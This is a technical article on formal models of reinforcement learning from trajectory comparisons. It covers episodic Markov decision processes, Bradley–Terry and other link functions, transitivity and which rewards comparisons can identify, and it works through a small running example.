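# Formal models of learning from trajectory comparisons in episodic decision processes

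## What is an episodic decision process?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can learn to act well by trying actions and observing what follows. In its standard form, the agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and tries to maximize its total reward. For many tasks, nobody knows what these numbers should be. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues give the striking example of a cancer treatment study that assigned a largely arbitrary reward of −60 to a patient's death. People who cannot put a number on an outcome can often still judge which of two courses of events went better, and preference-based reinforcement learning uses such judgements. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has become a standard tool for fine-tuning large language models (Chen, Chi and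 colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

To prove results about learning from trajectory comparisons, theorists need a precise model of what the agent does and what the judge compares. Most use the episodic Markov decision process, in which an agent acts for a fixed number of steps and then starts again.

### States, actions and steps

The process has six parts:

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
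- a set of actions;
- the horizon H, the number of steps in one episode;
- the start distribution ρ, where ρ(s) is the probability that an episode begins in state s;
- the transition probabilities Pₕ(s′|s,a), the chance that action a, taken in state s at step h, leads to state s′;
- the rewards rₕ(s,a), each a number between 0 and 1.

"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state, action and step. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) defines the process this way, with finite numbers of states and actions.

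The running example is a very small episodic decision process with horizon H = 2. In the start state, the agent chooses between "safe" and "risky". Safe always leads to state M (middling). Risky leads to state G (good) with probability 0.4 and to state B (bad) with probability 0.6. At step 2, every state has only one available action. The reward is 0 at step 1, and at step 2 it is 0.3 in M, 1 in G and 0 in B.

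A finite horizon means that every run ends, so its rewards have a finite total and a judge has a complete run to look at. Because rewards are bounded, a total over H steps lies between 0 and H, and the totals of two runs differ by at most H. Without such a bound, a shortfall of 0.05 from the best policy would mean little, since multiplying every reward by a thousand would multiply the shortfall by a thousand without changing which policy is best. Finite sets of states and actions guarantee that a best policy exists, and their sizes indicate how much there is to learn. Finite state and action sets are also the assumption that theorists drop most readily. In *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026) allow a continuum of states and actions inside a unit cube, and instead assume that rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly across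 it, in a precisely defined sense.

The subscript h allows the same action in the same state to have different effects early and late in an episode. *Towards Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (2020) omits it and treats only the stationary case, where transitions and rewards are the same at every step. Step dependence makes learning harder because there are H times as many transition distributions to estimate. Domingues and colleagues prove that, with S states and A actions, even a learner that sees the rewards needs on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes in the worst case to find a policy within ε of the best. With stationary transitions, the corresponding figure is SAH²/ε². (Both figures also carry a factor that grows slowly as the permitted probability of failure shrinks.) The distinction is partly a matter of notation, though, because the step can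 become part of the state, as *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. "In M at step 1" and "in M at step 2" then count as different states. The enlarged process has H times as many states and no longer needs the subscript.

### Policies

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and step, and πₕ(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s at step h. The policy is deterministic if these probabilities are all 0 or 1, and randomised otherwise. In the running example, a single number p, the probability of taking "risky", specifies each policy.

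A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far. Domingues and colleagues include earlier episodes in this history. Under their definition, a learning algorithm is itself a history-dependent policy, because its actions in episode 50 depend on what it observed in the first 49.

Within an episode, an agent that aims to maximise the expected sum of step rewards gains nothing from remembering how it reached its current state. Domingues and colleagues take this result from a theorem in Puterman's textbook. The rewards already collected are fixed, and the probabilities of everything still to come depend only on the current state and step, so two histories that reach the same state at the same step leave the agent with the same problem.

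The argument fails if the judge's score for a run is not a sum over steps. Suppose the judge prefers runs in which the last action differs from the first. The best last action then depends on the first, which the current state may not record. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows general trajectory scores of this kind, so it has to search among all history-dependent policies, whose number grows extremely fast. With two states, two actions and three steps, there are 2⁶ = 64 deterministic Markov policies. A deterministic history-dependent policy must instead pick an action for each of the 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 possible histories, so there are 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, such policies. Much of the paper's technical work is showing that the policies that could be optimal form a far more manageable set.

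### The probability of a trajectory

A trajectory τ is the full record of one run, τ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_H, a_H). Its probability under a policy π follows from the definitions one factor at a time. The run begins in s₁ with probability ρ(s₁). Given s₁, the policy takes a₁ with probability π₁(a₁|s₁). Given both, the next state is s₂ with probability P₁(s₂|s₁,a₁), and so on to the last action. By the chain rule of probability the factors multiply:

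Pr(τ|π) = ρ(s₁) · π₁(a₁|s₁) · P₁(s₂|s₁,a₁) · π₂(a₂|s₂) · … · π_H(a_H|s_H)

For a history-dependent policy, each action factor is conditioned on the whole record up to that point, and the other factors are unchanged. Papers differ slightly on where a trajectory ends. Domingues and colleagues end it at the state s_H, so they have no factor for the last action. Others also include the state that follows the last action, which requires one more transition factor.

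Only the action factors depend on the policy. The start and transition factors therefore cancel in the ratio of a trajectory's probabilities under two policies, so a learner can compute this ratio without knowing how the environment works. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli use the same fact in logarithmic form in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* to calculate how a small change in the policy affects a trajectory's probability.

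The running example has three possible trajectories. The start state and the single action at step 2 contribute factors of 1, which leaves the following:

| Trajectory | Probability under p | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| safe, then M | 1 − p | 0.3 |
| risky, then G | 0.4p | 1 |
| risky, then B | 0.6p | 0 |

### Return, value and the Bellman equations

The return R(τ) of a trajectory is the sum of its step rewards, r₁(s₁,a₁) + … + r_H(s_H,a_H). The value of a policy is the expected return of the trajectories it produces. In the example, the value is 0.3(1 − p) + 1 · 0.4p + 0 · 0.6p = 0.3 + 0.1p. The best policy always takes the risky action and has value 0.4. Always playing safe has value 0.3, and randomising gives a value in between.

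Listing every trajectory works for three of them and quickly becomes hopeless. With ten states, ten actions and ten steps there can be 10²⁰. The Bellman equations avoid the list by working backwards from the end of the episode. Fix a Markov policy π. Let Vₕ(s) be the expected reward from step h onwards for an agent in state s that follows π, and let Qₕ(s,a) be the same quantity for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Q is known as the Q-function, or action-value function. Then

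Qₕ(s,a) = rₕ(s,a) + Σ Pₕ(s′|s,a) · Vₕ₊₁(s′), summed over the next states s′,

Vₕ(s) = Σ πₕ(a|s) · Qₕ(s,a), summed over the actions a,

and the value after the last step is 0. Starting from step H, each pass through the two equations gives the values one step earlier, and averaging V₁ over the start distribution gives the value of the policy. For the process with 10²⁰ trajectories, the first equation needs only about ten thousand multiplications in all. To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, replace the average in the second equation by a maximum over actions, and let the policy take an action that attains it.

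In the running example, the values at step 2 are the rewards, which are 0.3 in M, 1 in G and 0 in B. At step 1, Q₁ of "safe" is 0.3, and Q₁ of "risky" is 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0 = 0.4. "Risky" has the higher value, so it is the action chosen, in agreement with the table.

Much of reinforcement learning uses discounting instead of a fixed horizon. The process continues forever, and a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, for some discount factor γ below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. This bound plays the role that H plays in the episodic model. The two models can favour different choices. Offered 0.5 now or 0.6 one step later, an agent with γ = 0.8 takes the 0.5, since the later reward is worth only 0.48 after discounting, whereas an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum over an episode waits. When transitions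 and rewards are stationary, a discounted agent faces the same problem each time it returns to a state, but an agent with a fixed horizon may do better to act differently when few steps remain, which is why episodic policies depend on the step.

A fixed horizon is the more natural choice for comparisons, because a judge can only look at runs that have ended. The older literature on preferences nevertheless developed from the discounted model. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) includes a discount factor in its formal definition, even though its trajectories are finite and the definition contains no reward to discount.

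### Comparisons in place of rewards

In the models that follow, the learner never observes the reward, but the reward still determines which policy is best.

1. The process supplies a start state. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, keep it fixed for simplicity; Pacchiano and colleagues draw it from a distribution that the learner knows; Pavlovic and colleagues let an adversary choose it.
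2. The learner picks two policies, using whatever it has learned from earlier episodes.
3. The learner runs both and observes two complete trajectories, τ and τ′, with all their states and actions.
4. The judge reports one bit: 1 for preferring τ, 0 for preferring τ′.

An episode of this kind, which Pavlovic and colleagues call a comparison round, contains two runs, and K is the number of pairs. They note that K episodes take 2KH steps in the environment. For these steps, the learner gets K bits from the judge. With H = 100 and K = 1,000, it takes 200,000 steps and receives 1,000 bits, whereas in the standard setting it would receive a separate reward after each step.

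The bit is random, so the judge might answer differently if shown the same two trajectories again. The model specifies the probability that the judge prefers τ to τ′. The usual choice, the Bradley–Terry model, makes this probability depend on the difference R(τ) − R(τ′). There are no ties, so the probabilities of preferring τ and preferring τ′ add up to 1.

In the running example, suppose the learner runs "always safe" against "always risky". The safe run ends in M every time, and the risky run ends in G or in B. The learner might observe "M against G; the judge preferred G". It does not learn that M was worth 0.3 and G worth 1, or that all the reward came at step 2. Not knowing when the reward came matters a good deal in longer episodes, because the Bellman equations need a reward for each step and the bit refers to the whole run. The learner can estimate the transition probabilities, 0.4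 and 0.6, without the judge, because it sees every state it visits and can count how often "risky" leads to G. Some analyses assume that the learner knows these probabilities from the outset. Pacchiano and colleagues give one algorithm for that case and another for unknown transitions.

### Work before 2017

The simplest case of the protocol, with only one state and H = 1, is the dueling bandit problem, which has its own literature. Here a trajectory is a single action, a policy is a probability distribution over actions, and each episode compares two actions. The name comes from the "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot machines among which a gambler must find the best. In the dueling version, the gambler learns only which of two machines did better. The earliest work on the problem that Pavlovic and colleagues cite is by Yue and Joachims, from 2009. Both Pavlovic and colleagues and Chen,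 Zhong and colleagues treat it as a special case of the process described here. With a longer horizon, the learner still chooses the policies but no longer controls which trajectories the judge compares.

Work on comparing longer behaviour began in robotics. *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, published in 2011, described a loop in which a robot demonstrates a policy, an expert ranks it against earlier ones, and the robot estimates a return from the rankings and uses it to build new candidates. The motivating application was swarm robotics, where the expert knows how the swarm should behave but cannot write a reward for the individual robot or demonstrate what it should do. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) tried to reduce the number of rankings needed. They grouped sensor and motor readings into clusters automatically, described each trajectory by the fraction of time the robot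 spent in each cluster, and scored it by a weighted sum of those fractions. They chose each new demonstration by the expected usefulness of the expert's ranking. On two standard test problems, an underpowered car on a hill and a simulated cancer treatment, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy.

Wilson and colleagues objected that this approach needs demonstrations long enough to show how a policy divides its time. They instead showed the expert pairs of short snippets that start in the same state. The snippets were ten steps long in three of their four test problems. In their model, the expert has a target policy in mind and tends to prefer the snippet that looks more like what that policy would have done, so the comparisons give information about a policy and involve no reward. In their tests, choosing the pairs actively could take far fewer queries than choosing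 them at random, although the "expert" was a program that answered according to the model.

Fürnkranz and colleagues, extending an earlier conference paper, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), asked what remains of reinforcement learning without the assumption of a numerical return. They started from a partial order on trajectories, in which some pairs may be incomparable. A policy produces a probability distribution over trajectories, so comparing policies means comparing distributions, and for this they proposed a form of stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every trajectory, it is at least as likely to produce something at least as good. This requirement is strict enough that it can leave policies unranked. In the running example, G is preferred to M and M to B. A policy that takes "risky" with probability p reaches G with probability 0.4p and reaches M or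 better with probability 1 − 0.6p. Raising p increases the first probability and lowers the second, so no two of these policies are ranked.

In their 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues collected this work under a common definition, the Markov decision process with preferences, in which the probability that an expert prefers one trajectory to another replaces the reward. They distinguished comparisons of actions, of states and of trajectories, and showed that the first two can be reduced to the third. Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, still use this definition and report that trajectory comparisons are the most common kind.

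The survey states the learner's goal without mentioning value. The policy should make preferred trajectories likely and the others unlikely, for instance by maximising the difference between their probabilities. Because several preferences can conflict, the survey suggests combining them in a weighted sum, which the methods it covers used with equal weights. In the running example, the preference for G over M contributes 0.4p − (1 − p), that for M over B contributes (1 − p) − 0.6p, and that for G over B contributes 0.4p − 0.6p. The sum is −0.4p, and the policy that maximises it always plays safe, although "risky" has the higher value. Other weights would give another answer, and the order of the three outcomes does not determine which weights are right. The order would be the same if M were worth 0.5, and safe would then be the better choice.

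## How does a hidden reward determine which trajectory is preferred?

A judge whose answers vary can reveal how far apart the three outcomes in the running example are, not just their order. If the judge prefers G to M almost every time, but M to B only slightly more often than not, then M is probably closer to B than to G. Most of the theory builds on this idea by treating each comparison as the toss of a biased coin, whose bias depends on the difference in return between the two trajectories.

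### The comparison as a biased coin

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, write the probability that the judge prefers the first of two trajectories as

Pr(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)),

where ≻ stands for "is preferred to" and σ is the link function. Both trajectories must be runs that the learner has really produced, since people may not be able to judge artificial ones.

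The link function must increase, so that a larger advantage makes a preference more likely. It must also satisfy σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1, because there are no ties and the order of presentation makes no difference. Setting x = 0 gives σ(0) = ½, so the judge is equally likely to prefer either of two runs with equal return. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019) note in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the judge then prefers a run more than half the time exactly when its return is higher. With enough repetitions, the majority answer is therefore right even though any single answer can be wrong.

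The formula also implies that the error rate depends only on the difference in return between the two trajectories. If that difference is the same, two nearly identical trajectories are as hard to compare as two very different ones.

### Why the logistic function?

The usual link is the logistic function, which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo published the model in 1928 for rating chess players, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects about two dozen ways to arrive at it.

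One of them, which they credit to Good, starts from odds, the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. Suppose that odds multiply along a chain: if the judge favours τ₁ over τ₂ by 2 to 1, and τ₂ over τ₃ by 3 to 1, then the judge favours τ₁ over τ₃ by 6 to 1. Let L(x) be the logarithm of the odds when the difference in return is x, so that L(x) = log(σ(x)/(1 − σ(x))). If τ₁ is ahead of τ₂ by x and τ₂ is ahead of τ₃ by y, then τ₁ is ahead of τ₃ by x + y. Multiplying odds means adding their logarithms, so

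L(x + y) = L(x) + L(y).

The only increasing functions that satisfy this for all x and y are straight lines through the origin, L(x) = βx with β > 0. Solving for σ gives

σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−βx)).

Good's argument shows, without using rewards, that every option has some strength and that the log-odds of preferring one option to another are the difference between their strengths. Equating a trajectory's strength with its total reward is a separate and much stronger assumption.

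Another derivation starts from errors of perception. In Thurstone's 1927 account, the judge perceives the worth of each option with an independent random error and prefers whichever seems better. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the link is the probit function, the cumulative distribution function of a normal variable. If they follow a Gumbel distribution, which describes the largest of many random quantities, the link is logistic. Hamilton and colleagues recount a psychological interpretation by Thompson and Singh, in which the errors are normal if an impression is the average of many small stimuli and typically Gumbel if it is the strongest of them.

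Luce's choice axiom also leads to the logistic form. The axiom is that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on which other options are available, and it extends the formula to choices among more than two trajectories.

### The scale and the alternatives

β controls how reliably the judge prefers the trajectory with the higher return. As β approaches 0, each choice approaches a fair coin flip, and as β grows, the judge almost always prefers the higher return. Novoseller and colleagues use a temperature equal to 1/β instead. The table applies several links to the running example, where the returns are 1 for G, 0.3 for M and 0 for B. The probit column uses the error size that makes it agree with the logistic column at β = 1 when comparing G with B.

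| Comparison | Logistic, β = 1 | Logistic, β = 5 | Probit | Step function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G preferred to M | 0.668 | 0.971 | 0.667 | 1 |
| B preferred to M | 0.426 | 0.182 | 0.427 | 0 |
| G preferred to B | 0.731 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 1 |

At β = 1, the judge prefers the worst outcome to the middling one 43% of the time. The probit and logistic columns are almost identical, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data about equally well. Their predictions diverge when the difference in reward is large. For a gap of 10, which a ten-step episode allows, the logistic judge at β = 1 prefers the worse run about once in 22,000 comparisons, while the probit judge from the table does so less than once in a billion.

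The step function describes a judge who never errs. This judge's answers reveal less than a logistic judge's because they show only which trajectory has the higher reward, not by how much. If M were worth 0.5, the step column would stay the same, but the logistic probabilities at β = 1 would become 0.622, 0.378 and 0.731. Wang and colleagues prove that a step function can make the best policy impossible to identify.

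Novoseller and colleagues use a linear link, σ(x) = ½ + cx, for their theoretical analysis. Each answer is then a noisy measurement of the difference in return, so ordinary linear regression applies. However, the formula gives a valid probability only when this difference is at most 1/(2c) in absolute value.

In the logistic formula, β and the rewards appear only as a product, so doubling β has the same effect as doubling every reward. Many papers therefore omit β and absorb it into the rewards. When the rewards have a fixed scale, such as the range from 0 to 1, β can be interpreted separately.

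### Scores that add up, and scores that do not

So far, a trajectory's score has been its return, the sum of its step rewards. Novoseller and colleagues write this sum as the dot product of the trajectory's visit counts for each state–action pair and the pairs' hidden rewards. The running example has five pairs: "safe" and "risky" in the start state, and the single action in each of M, G and B. The trajectory "risky, then G" has visit counts (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and the rewards are (0, 0, 0.3, 1, 0), so multiplying entry by entry and adding gives 1. The five unknown rewards determine the score of every possible trajectory. Once the learner has estimated them, it can find a good policy with the Bellman equations.

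Scoring a trajectory by the sum of its step rewards involves an assumption about the judge as well as the task. Wirth and colleagues warn that splitting a score into step rewards leads to errors if the judge's criterion is not Markovian, which easily happens when the judge knows more about the situation than the learner's state description includes.

Pacchiano and colleagues relax the assumption. They describe each trajectory by d features φ₁(τ), …, φ_d(τ), which the learner can compute, and score it by a weighted sum with unknown weights:

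score(τ) = w₁φ₁(τ) + … + w_dφ_d(τ).

The probability that one run is preferred to another is the logistic function of its score minus the other's. If the features are visit counts, the score is a sum of step rewards. But a feature can also describe the whole run, such as whether a robot dropped anything. This feature has the same value for three drops as for one, so no fixed penalty per drop can reproduce it. Akrour and colleagues used the fraction of time spent in each cluster of sensor readings. When all runs have the same length H, this fraction is a count divided by H, so it can be written as a sum over steps.

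A weighted sum can express complicated rewards, because the designer can make the features as elaborate as they like. The strong assumption is that the learner knows the features in advance. If the judge cares about drops and no feature records them, no choice of weights will make the reward account for them.

### A task that needs memory

A task with H = 2 shows how much an agent without memory can lose when the score cannot be written as a sum of per-step rewards. The episode begins in state L or R, with probability ½ each, and the only action leads to state C. In C, the agent chooses "left" or "right". The score is 1 if the choice matches the start state and 0 otherwise.

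A Markov policy's choice at step 2 depends only on the current state, C, so it chooses "left" with the same probability q whatever the start state was. Its expected score is ½q + ½(1 − q) = ½ for every q. A policy that also uses the start state can score 1.

No step rewards can reproduce this score. Suppose L and R were worth l and r, and the choices "left" and "right" in C were worth u and v. The two matching runs would require l + u = 1 and r + v = 1, so l + r + u + v = 2. The two mismatched runs would require l + v = 0 and r + u = 0, so the same sum would have to be 0. The model of Pacchiano and colleagues can reproduce the score with a single feature that is 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

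The agent needs memory here because what it has to remember is random. If the judge only wants the second action to differ from the first, a Markov policy can succeed by taking one action at step 1 and the other at step 2.

One remedy is to split C into two states, "C after L" and "C after R". The score is then an ordinary step reward, and a Markov policy is optimal again. But in general the state may have to record the entire history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with H. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead defines the process so that both the rewards and the next observation may depend on the episode's entire history so far.

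Memory can be useful even when the score is a sum, if the learner maximises something other than the expected score. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a judge who labels single runs as successes or failures. The probability of success is the logistic function of the score, and the learner wants as many successes as possible. Suppose chance has brought the score to 4 or −4, and the current state does not record which. The agent can stop or take a gamble that adds 3 or −3 with equal probability. At 4, stopping succeeds with probability 0.982 and gambling with probability 0.865. At −4, the probabilities are 0.018 and 0.135. The agent should gamble only at −4, so it needs to remember the score. An agent that maximises the expected score is indifferent between the two choices, because the gamble adds nothing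 on average.

*Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) uses a related model that replaces the label with one of several grades for the whole run. The best policy may depend on history in this model too.

### Preferences without a score

Chen and colleagues drop the score altogether in *Human-in-the-loop*. Their model has a function f(τ₁,τ₂), the probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂, with values between 0 and 1 and the single consistency condition

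f(τ₁,τ₂) + f(τ₂,τ₁) = 1.

In the running example, any two of the three probabilities determine the third under the Bradley–Terry model. The log-odds are 0.7 for G over M and 0.3 for M over B, so they add to 1 for G over B, a probability of 0.731. With a general f, two of the probabilities do not constrain the third.

A judge who weighs several criteria may have preferences that no hidden reward can produce. For example, a judge might compare car journeys by speed, smoothness and fuel use, and prefer whichever does better on two of the three. If journey X ranks first, second and third on these criteria, Y ranks second, third and first, and Z ranks third, first and second, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. No assignment of scores can produce this cycle, since X would have to score higher than itself. Wirth and colleagues state that a scalar utility always exists if no two trajectories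 are incomparable, but the preferences must also be transitive, and here they are not, even though all three journeys are comparable.

### What the models assume about transitivity

Any model that gives each trajectory one score and applies an increasing link function to the difference in scores satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. This means that if the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ at least half the time, and τ₂ to τ₃ at least half the time, then the probability of preferring τ₁ to τ₃ is at least as large as the larger of those two probabilities. The property holds whether the score is a sum of step rewards or a weighted sum of features of the whole trajectory. With a logistic link, the odds of preferring τ₁ to τ₃ also equal the odds of preferring τ₁ to τ₂ multiplied by the odds of preferring τ₂ to τ₃.

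A judge's answers can be circular even when the underlying preference probabilities are transitive. At β = 1 in the running example, three separate comparisons give G over M, M over B and B over G with probability 0.668 × 0.574 × 0.269 = 0.103. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so about one triple of answers in five is circular even though the judge's reward is consistent. Distinguishing a noisy judge from one with intransitive preferences therefore requires repeated comparisons.

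Some work assumes transitivity without assuming a score or a link. Pacchiano and colleagues report that a 2020 algorithm by Xu and colleagues relies on strong stochastic transitivity and a "stochastic triangle inequality", which limits how fast preferences can strengthen along a chain. Chen and colleagues assume only that some policy, possibly randomised, is preferred to every other policy at least half the time. This condition applies to policies, so preferences between individual trajectories can still form cycles.

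### What the bounds do

The theorems also require bounded features and weights. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that every trajectory's feature vector has length at most B and that the weight vector has length at most W. Every score then lies between −WB and WB, so two scores differ by at most 2WB. If WB = 1, the judge's probabilities stay between 0.119 and 0.881. The link is never flat in this range, so changing a trajectory's score always noticeably changes how often the judge prefers it.

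Because the formula has no separate β, W also limits how reliably the judge can pick the trajectory with the higher reward. If the features are sums over steps and each step contributes a vector of length at most B′, then B can be as large as B′H, so an expression containing B can depend on the horizon H even if H does not appear in it.

Chen and colleagues place similar bounds on features of a pair of trajectories, which are more flexible than a difference between the features of two runs. For example, a single feature equal to 1 for the pairs (X,Y), (Y,Z) and (Z,X), and to −1 for the reversed pairs, can represent the cycle of car journeys. When f is linear in such features, the estimate of how hard f is to learn depends on the bounds only logarithmically. When f passes through a curved link, the estimate also contains the squared ratio of the link's largest slope to its smallest. For the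 logistic function with β = 1, this square is about 6 if differences stay below 2, and about 30 million if they can reach 10.

An unrestricted f would be hopeless to learn, because comparing one pair of trajectories would provide no information about any other pair. Chen and colleagues therefore restrict f to a class of functions with finite eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of surprises possible before the data determine the function.

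### Whole runs, segments and single actions

A judge can compare segments of trajectories instead of complete episodes. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano et al. (2017) asked non-experts to compare pairs of segments and used their answers to train agents to play Atari games. The same comparison formula applies if a segment's return is the sum of the rewards inside it. This requires a reward for each step, since a score defined only for whole trajectories gives no value for a segment.

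If β is the same for all lengths and one behaviour earns 0.1 more per step than another, a judge with β = 1 prefers it with probability 0.525 after one step and 0.924 after 25 steps. A judge who responds to average quality would not become more certain with length, so a model fitted to this judge's choices between short segments would overstate the judge's reliability on long ones.

At the other extreme, the judge compares single state–action pairs. Wang and colleagues treat a pair as an incomplete trajectory and apply the link to the difference in immediate reward. Wirth and colleagues point out that comparisons of actions are ambiguous, because the judge may consider either immediate reward or expected return. In the running example, "safe" and "risky" both have immediate reward 0 in the start state, so a judge of immediate rewards prefers each with probability 0.5. A judge who looks ahead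 compares the expected returns, 0.3 and 0.4, and at β = 1 prefers "risky" with probability 0.525. Only the second judge's answers show which action to take, but this judge has to know what is likely to follow. A rival model of human judgement, based on regret, assumes that judges also look ahead when they compare segments.

A judge who compares whole runs doesn't need to make this forecast, because the judge can see the consequences. Instead, the learner must work out which of the H steps led to the preference, a task known as temporal credit assignment. Wirth and colleagues add that this is especially hard when the two runs begin in different states, because the judge may have preferred the better starting state rather than the better behaviour.

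## What can comparisons reveal about the reward, and how precisely?

Suppose the judge answers each comparison so many times that the learner knows every preference probability exactly. If the learner also knows the link function, it can calculate the difference in return between any two trajectories. For example, under the logistic link with β = 1, if the judge prefers G to M with probability 0.668, then G's return is higher by log(0.668/0.332) ≈ 0.7. The learner cannot recover the returns themselves, because the probabilities depend only on the differences.

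The differences are enough to find the best policy. In the running example, "risky" leads to G with probability 0.4 and to B with probability 0.6, so its advantage over "safe" is 0.4 · 0.7 + 0.6 · (−0.3) = 0.1. The learner can work this out without knowing that M is worth 0.3.

### Changes that no comparison can detect

Adding the same constant to every return changes neither the comparisons nor the ranking of policies. Moving reward from one step to another can also leave both unchanged. If both actions at step 1 earned 0.1 more and all three states at step 2 earned 0.1 less, every trajectory would have the same return as before.

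Both changes are examples of potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. Choose any number Φₕ(s), called a potential, for each state and step, with a potential of 0 after the last step. Then change the rewards to

r′ₕ(s,a,s′) = rₕ(s,a) + Φₕ₊₁(s′) − Φₕ(s).

The reward at each step now includes the potential of the next state minus that of the current one. Over a whole episode these terms cancel except for the first, so R′(τ) = R(τ) − Φ₁(s₁). Moving 0.1 from step 2 to step 1 corresponds to a potential of 0.1 in every state at step 2 and 0 at step 1. Policies don't affect where an episode starts, so shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

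Shaping affects comparisons between runs with different start states if the potential differs between those states. In the protocol of Pavlovic and colleagues, both runs in a pair share a start state, so the learner cannot learn whether one start state is better than another. It does not need this information because it cannot choose the start state.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study infinitely long trajectories with discounting, where potential shaping multiplies the next state's potential by a factor γ. They prove that, given the exact probabilities of logistic comparisons between complete trajectories, the only undetectable changes to the reward are potential shaping with the same potential in every start state and any change to the reward of transitions that can never occur.

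Impossible transitions matter if the environment later changes. In the running example, "safe" and M always occur together, so a learner may credit the 0.3 to the action instead of the state. A learner that does this assigns M a reward of 0. If "risky" then starts to lead to M with probability 0.9 and to G with probability 0.1, its true value is 0.9 · 0.3 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.37, against 0.3 for "safe". But the learner values "risky" at only 0.1, so it switches to "safe". No comparison in the original environment could have prevented this mistake, because "risky" never led to M there.

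The constant matters when a task involves an absolute standard, such as a minimum level of safety. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore also asks the judge whether a single trajectory is harmless. The probability that the judge says yes depends on how far the trajectory's harmlessness score lies above a threshold. Skalse and colleagues show that comparisons can also determine the constant if the judge compares fragments of any length, including an empty one. An empty fragment has return 0, so comparing a single step with it reveals that step's reward.

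### An unknown link function

If the learner knows that the link is logistic, it doesn't need to know β to identify the best policy, because β affects only the scale of the estimated rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learner doesn't know the shape of the link, the best policy can be impossible to identify, even when the learner has narrowed the link down to two candidates and knows every preference probability exactly.

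The running example proves this. The learner knows the three probabilities in the table below. These probabilities fit the logistic link with the true returns (G = 1, M = 0.3, B = 0), but they also fit another link with the returns G = 0.9, M = 0.4, B = 0.

| Comparison | Probability | Difference with true returns | Difference with alternative returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| G preferred to M | 0.668 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
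| M preferred to B | 0.574 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| G preferred to B | 0.731 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The alternative link must take the value 0.574 at 0.4, 0.668 at 0.5 and 0.731 at 0.9. We can join these points with straight lines, starting from ½ at 0, and set σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x) for negative differences. The resulting function is increasing and meets every requirement on a link. "Risky" is worth 0.4 and "safe" 0.3 with the true returns, but with the alternative returns "risky" is worth 0.4 · 0.9 = 0.36 and "safe" 0.4. The best policy therefore differs between the two sets of returns, and further comparisons of the same three trajectories cannot show which set is correct.

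We can still infer from the comparisons that M lies less than halfway from B to G. Every link is increasing, so a higher probability means a larger difference, and G must be further from M than M is from B. Any position below halfway fits some link, but "risky" is the better choice only if M lies less than 0.4 of the way from B to G, so the comparisons don't determine which choice is better. If "risky" led to G with probability 0.5 or more, it would be the better choice under every possible link.

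The alternative link is unusual in having a steep stretch between 0.4 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues use a less extreme one in their own proof, a straight line that becomes about half as steep beyond 0.3. Their example contains an error, since both fits rank the same action higher with the printed numbers, but swapping the probabilities 0.39 and 0.61 fixes it. The logistic fit then puts the middle outcome 0.62 of the way from worst to best, and the other fit puts it at 0.60. The two fits lead to different choices only for gambles whose chance of success is between 0.60 and 0.62, where a wrong choice loses little reward. Similarly, a learner that wrongly assumed a probit link in the running example would put M about 0.30 of the way up, which is almost exactly right. How much harm a wrong link does depends on how much the candidate links differ. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) later studies learning with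 an unknown link.

### A judge who never errs

The same example illustrates Wang and colleagues' other impossibility result, for the step function. The order B, M, G is the same whether M is worth 0.3 or 0.5, so it does not determine the best policy, and repeating the comparisons adds no information. A noisy judge reveals more only if the noise depends on the size of the difference in a known way. Skalse and colleagues stress this condition and point out that many other kinds of noise would not reveal sizes. Their results also assume unlimited data.

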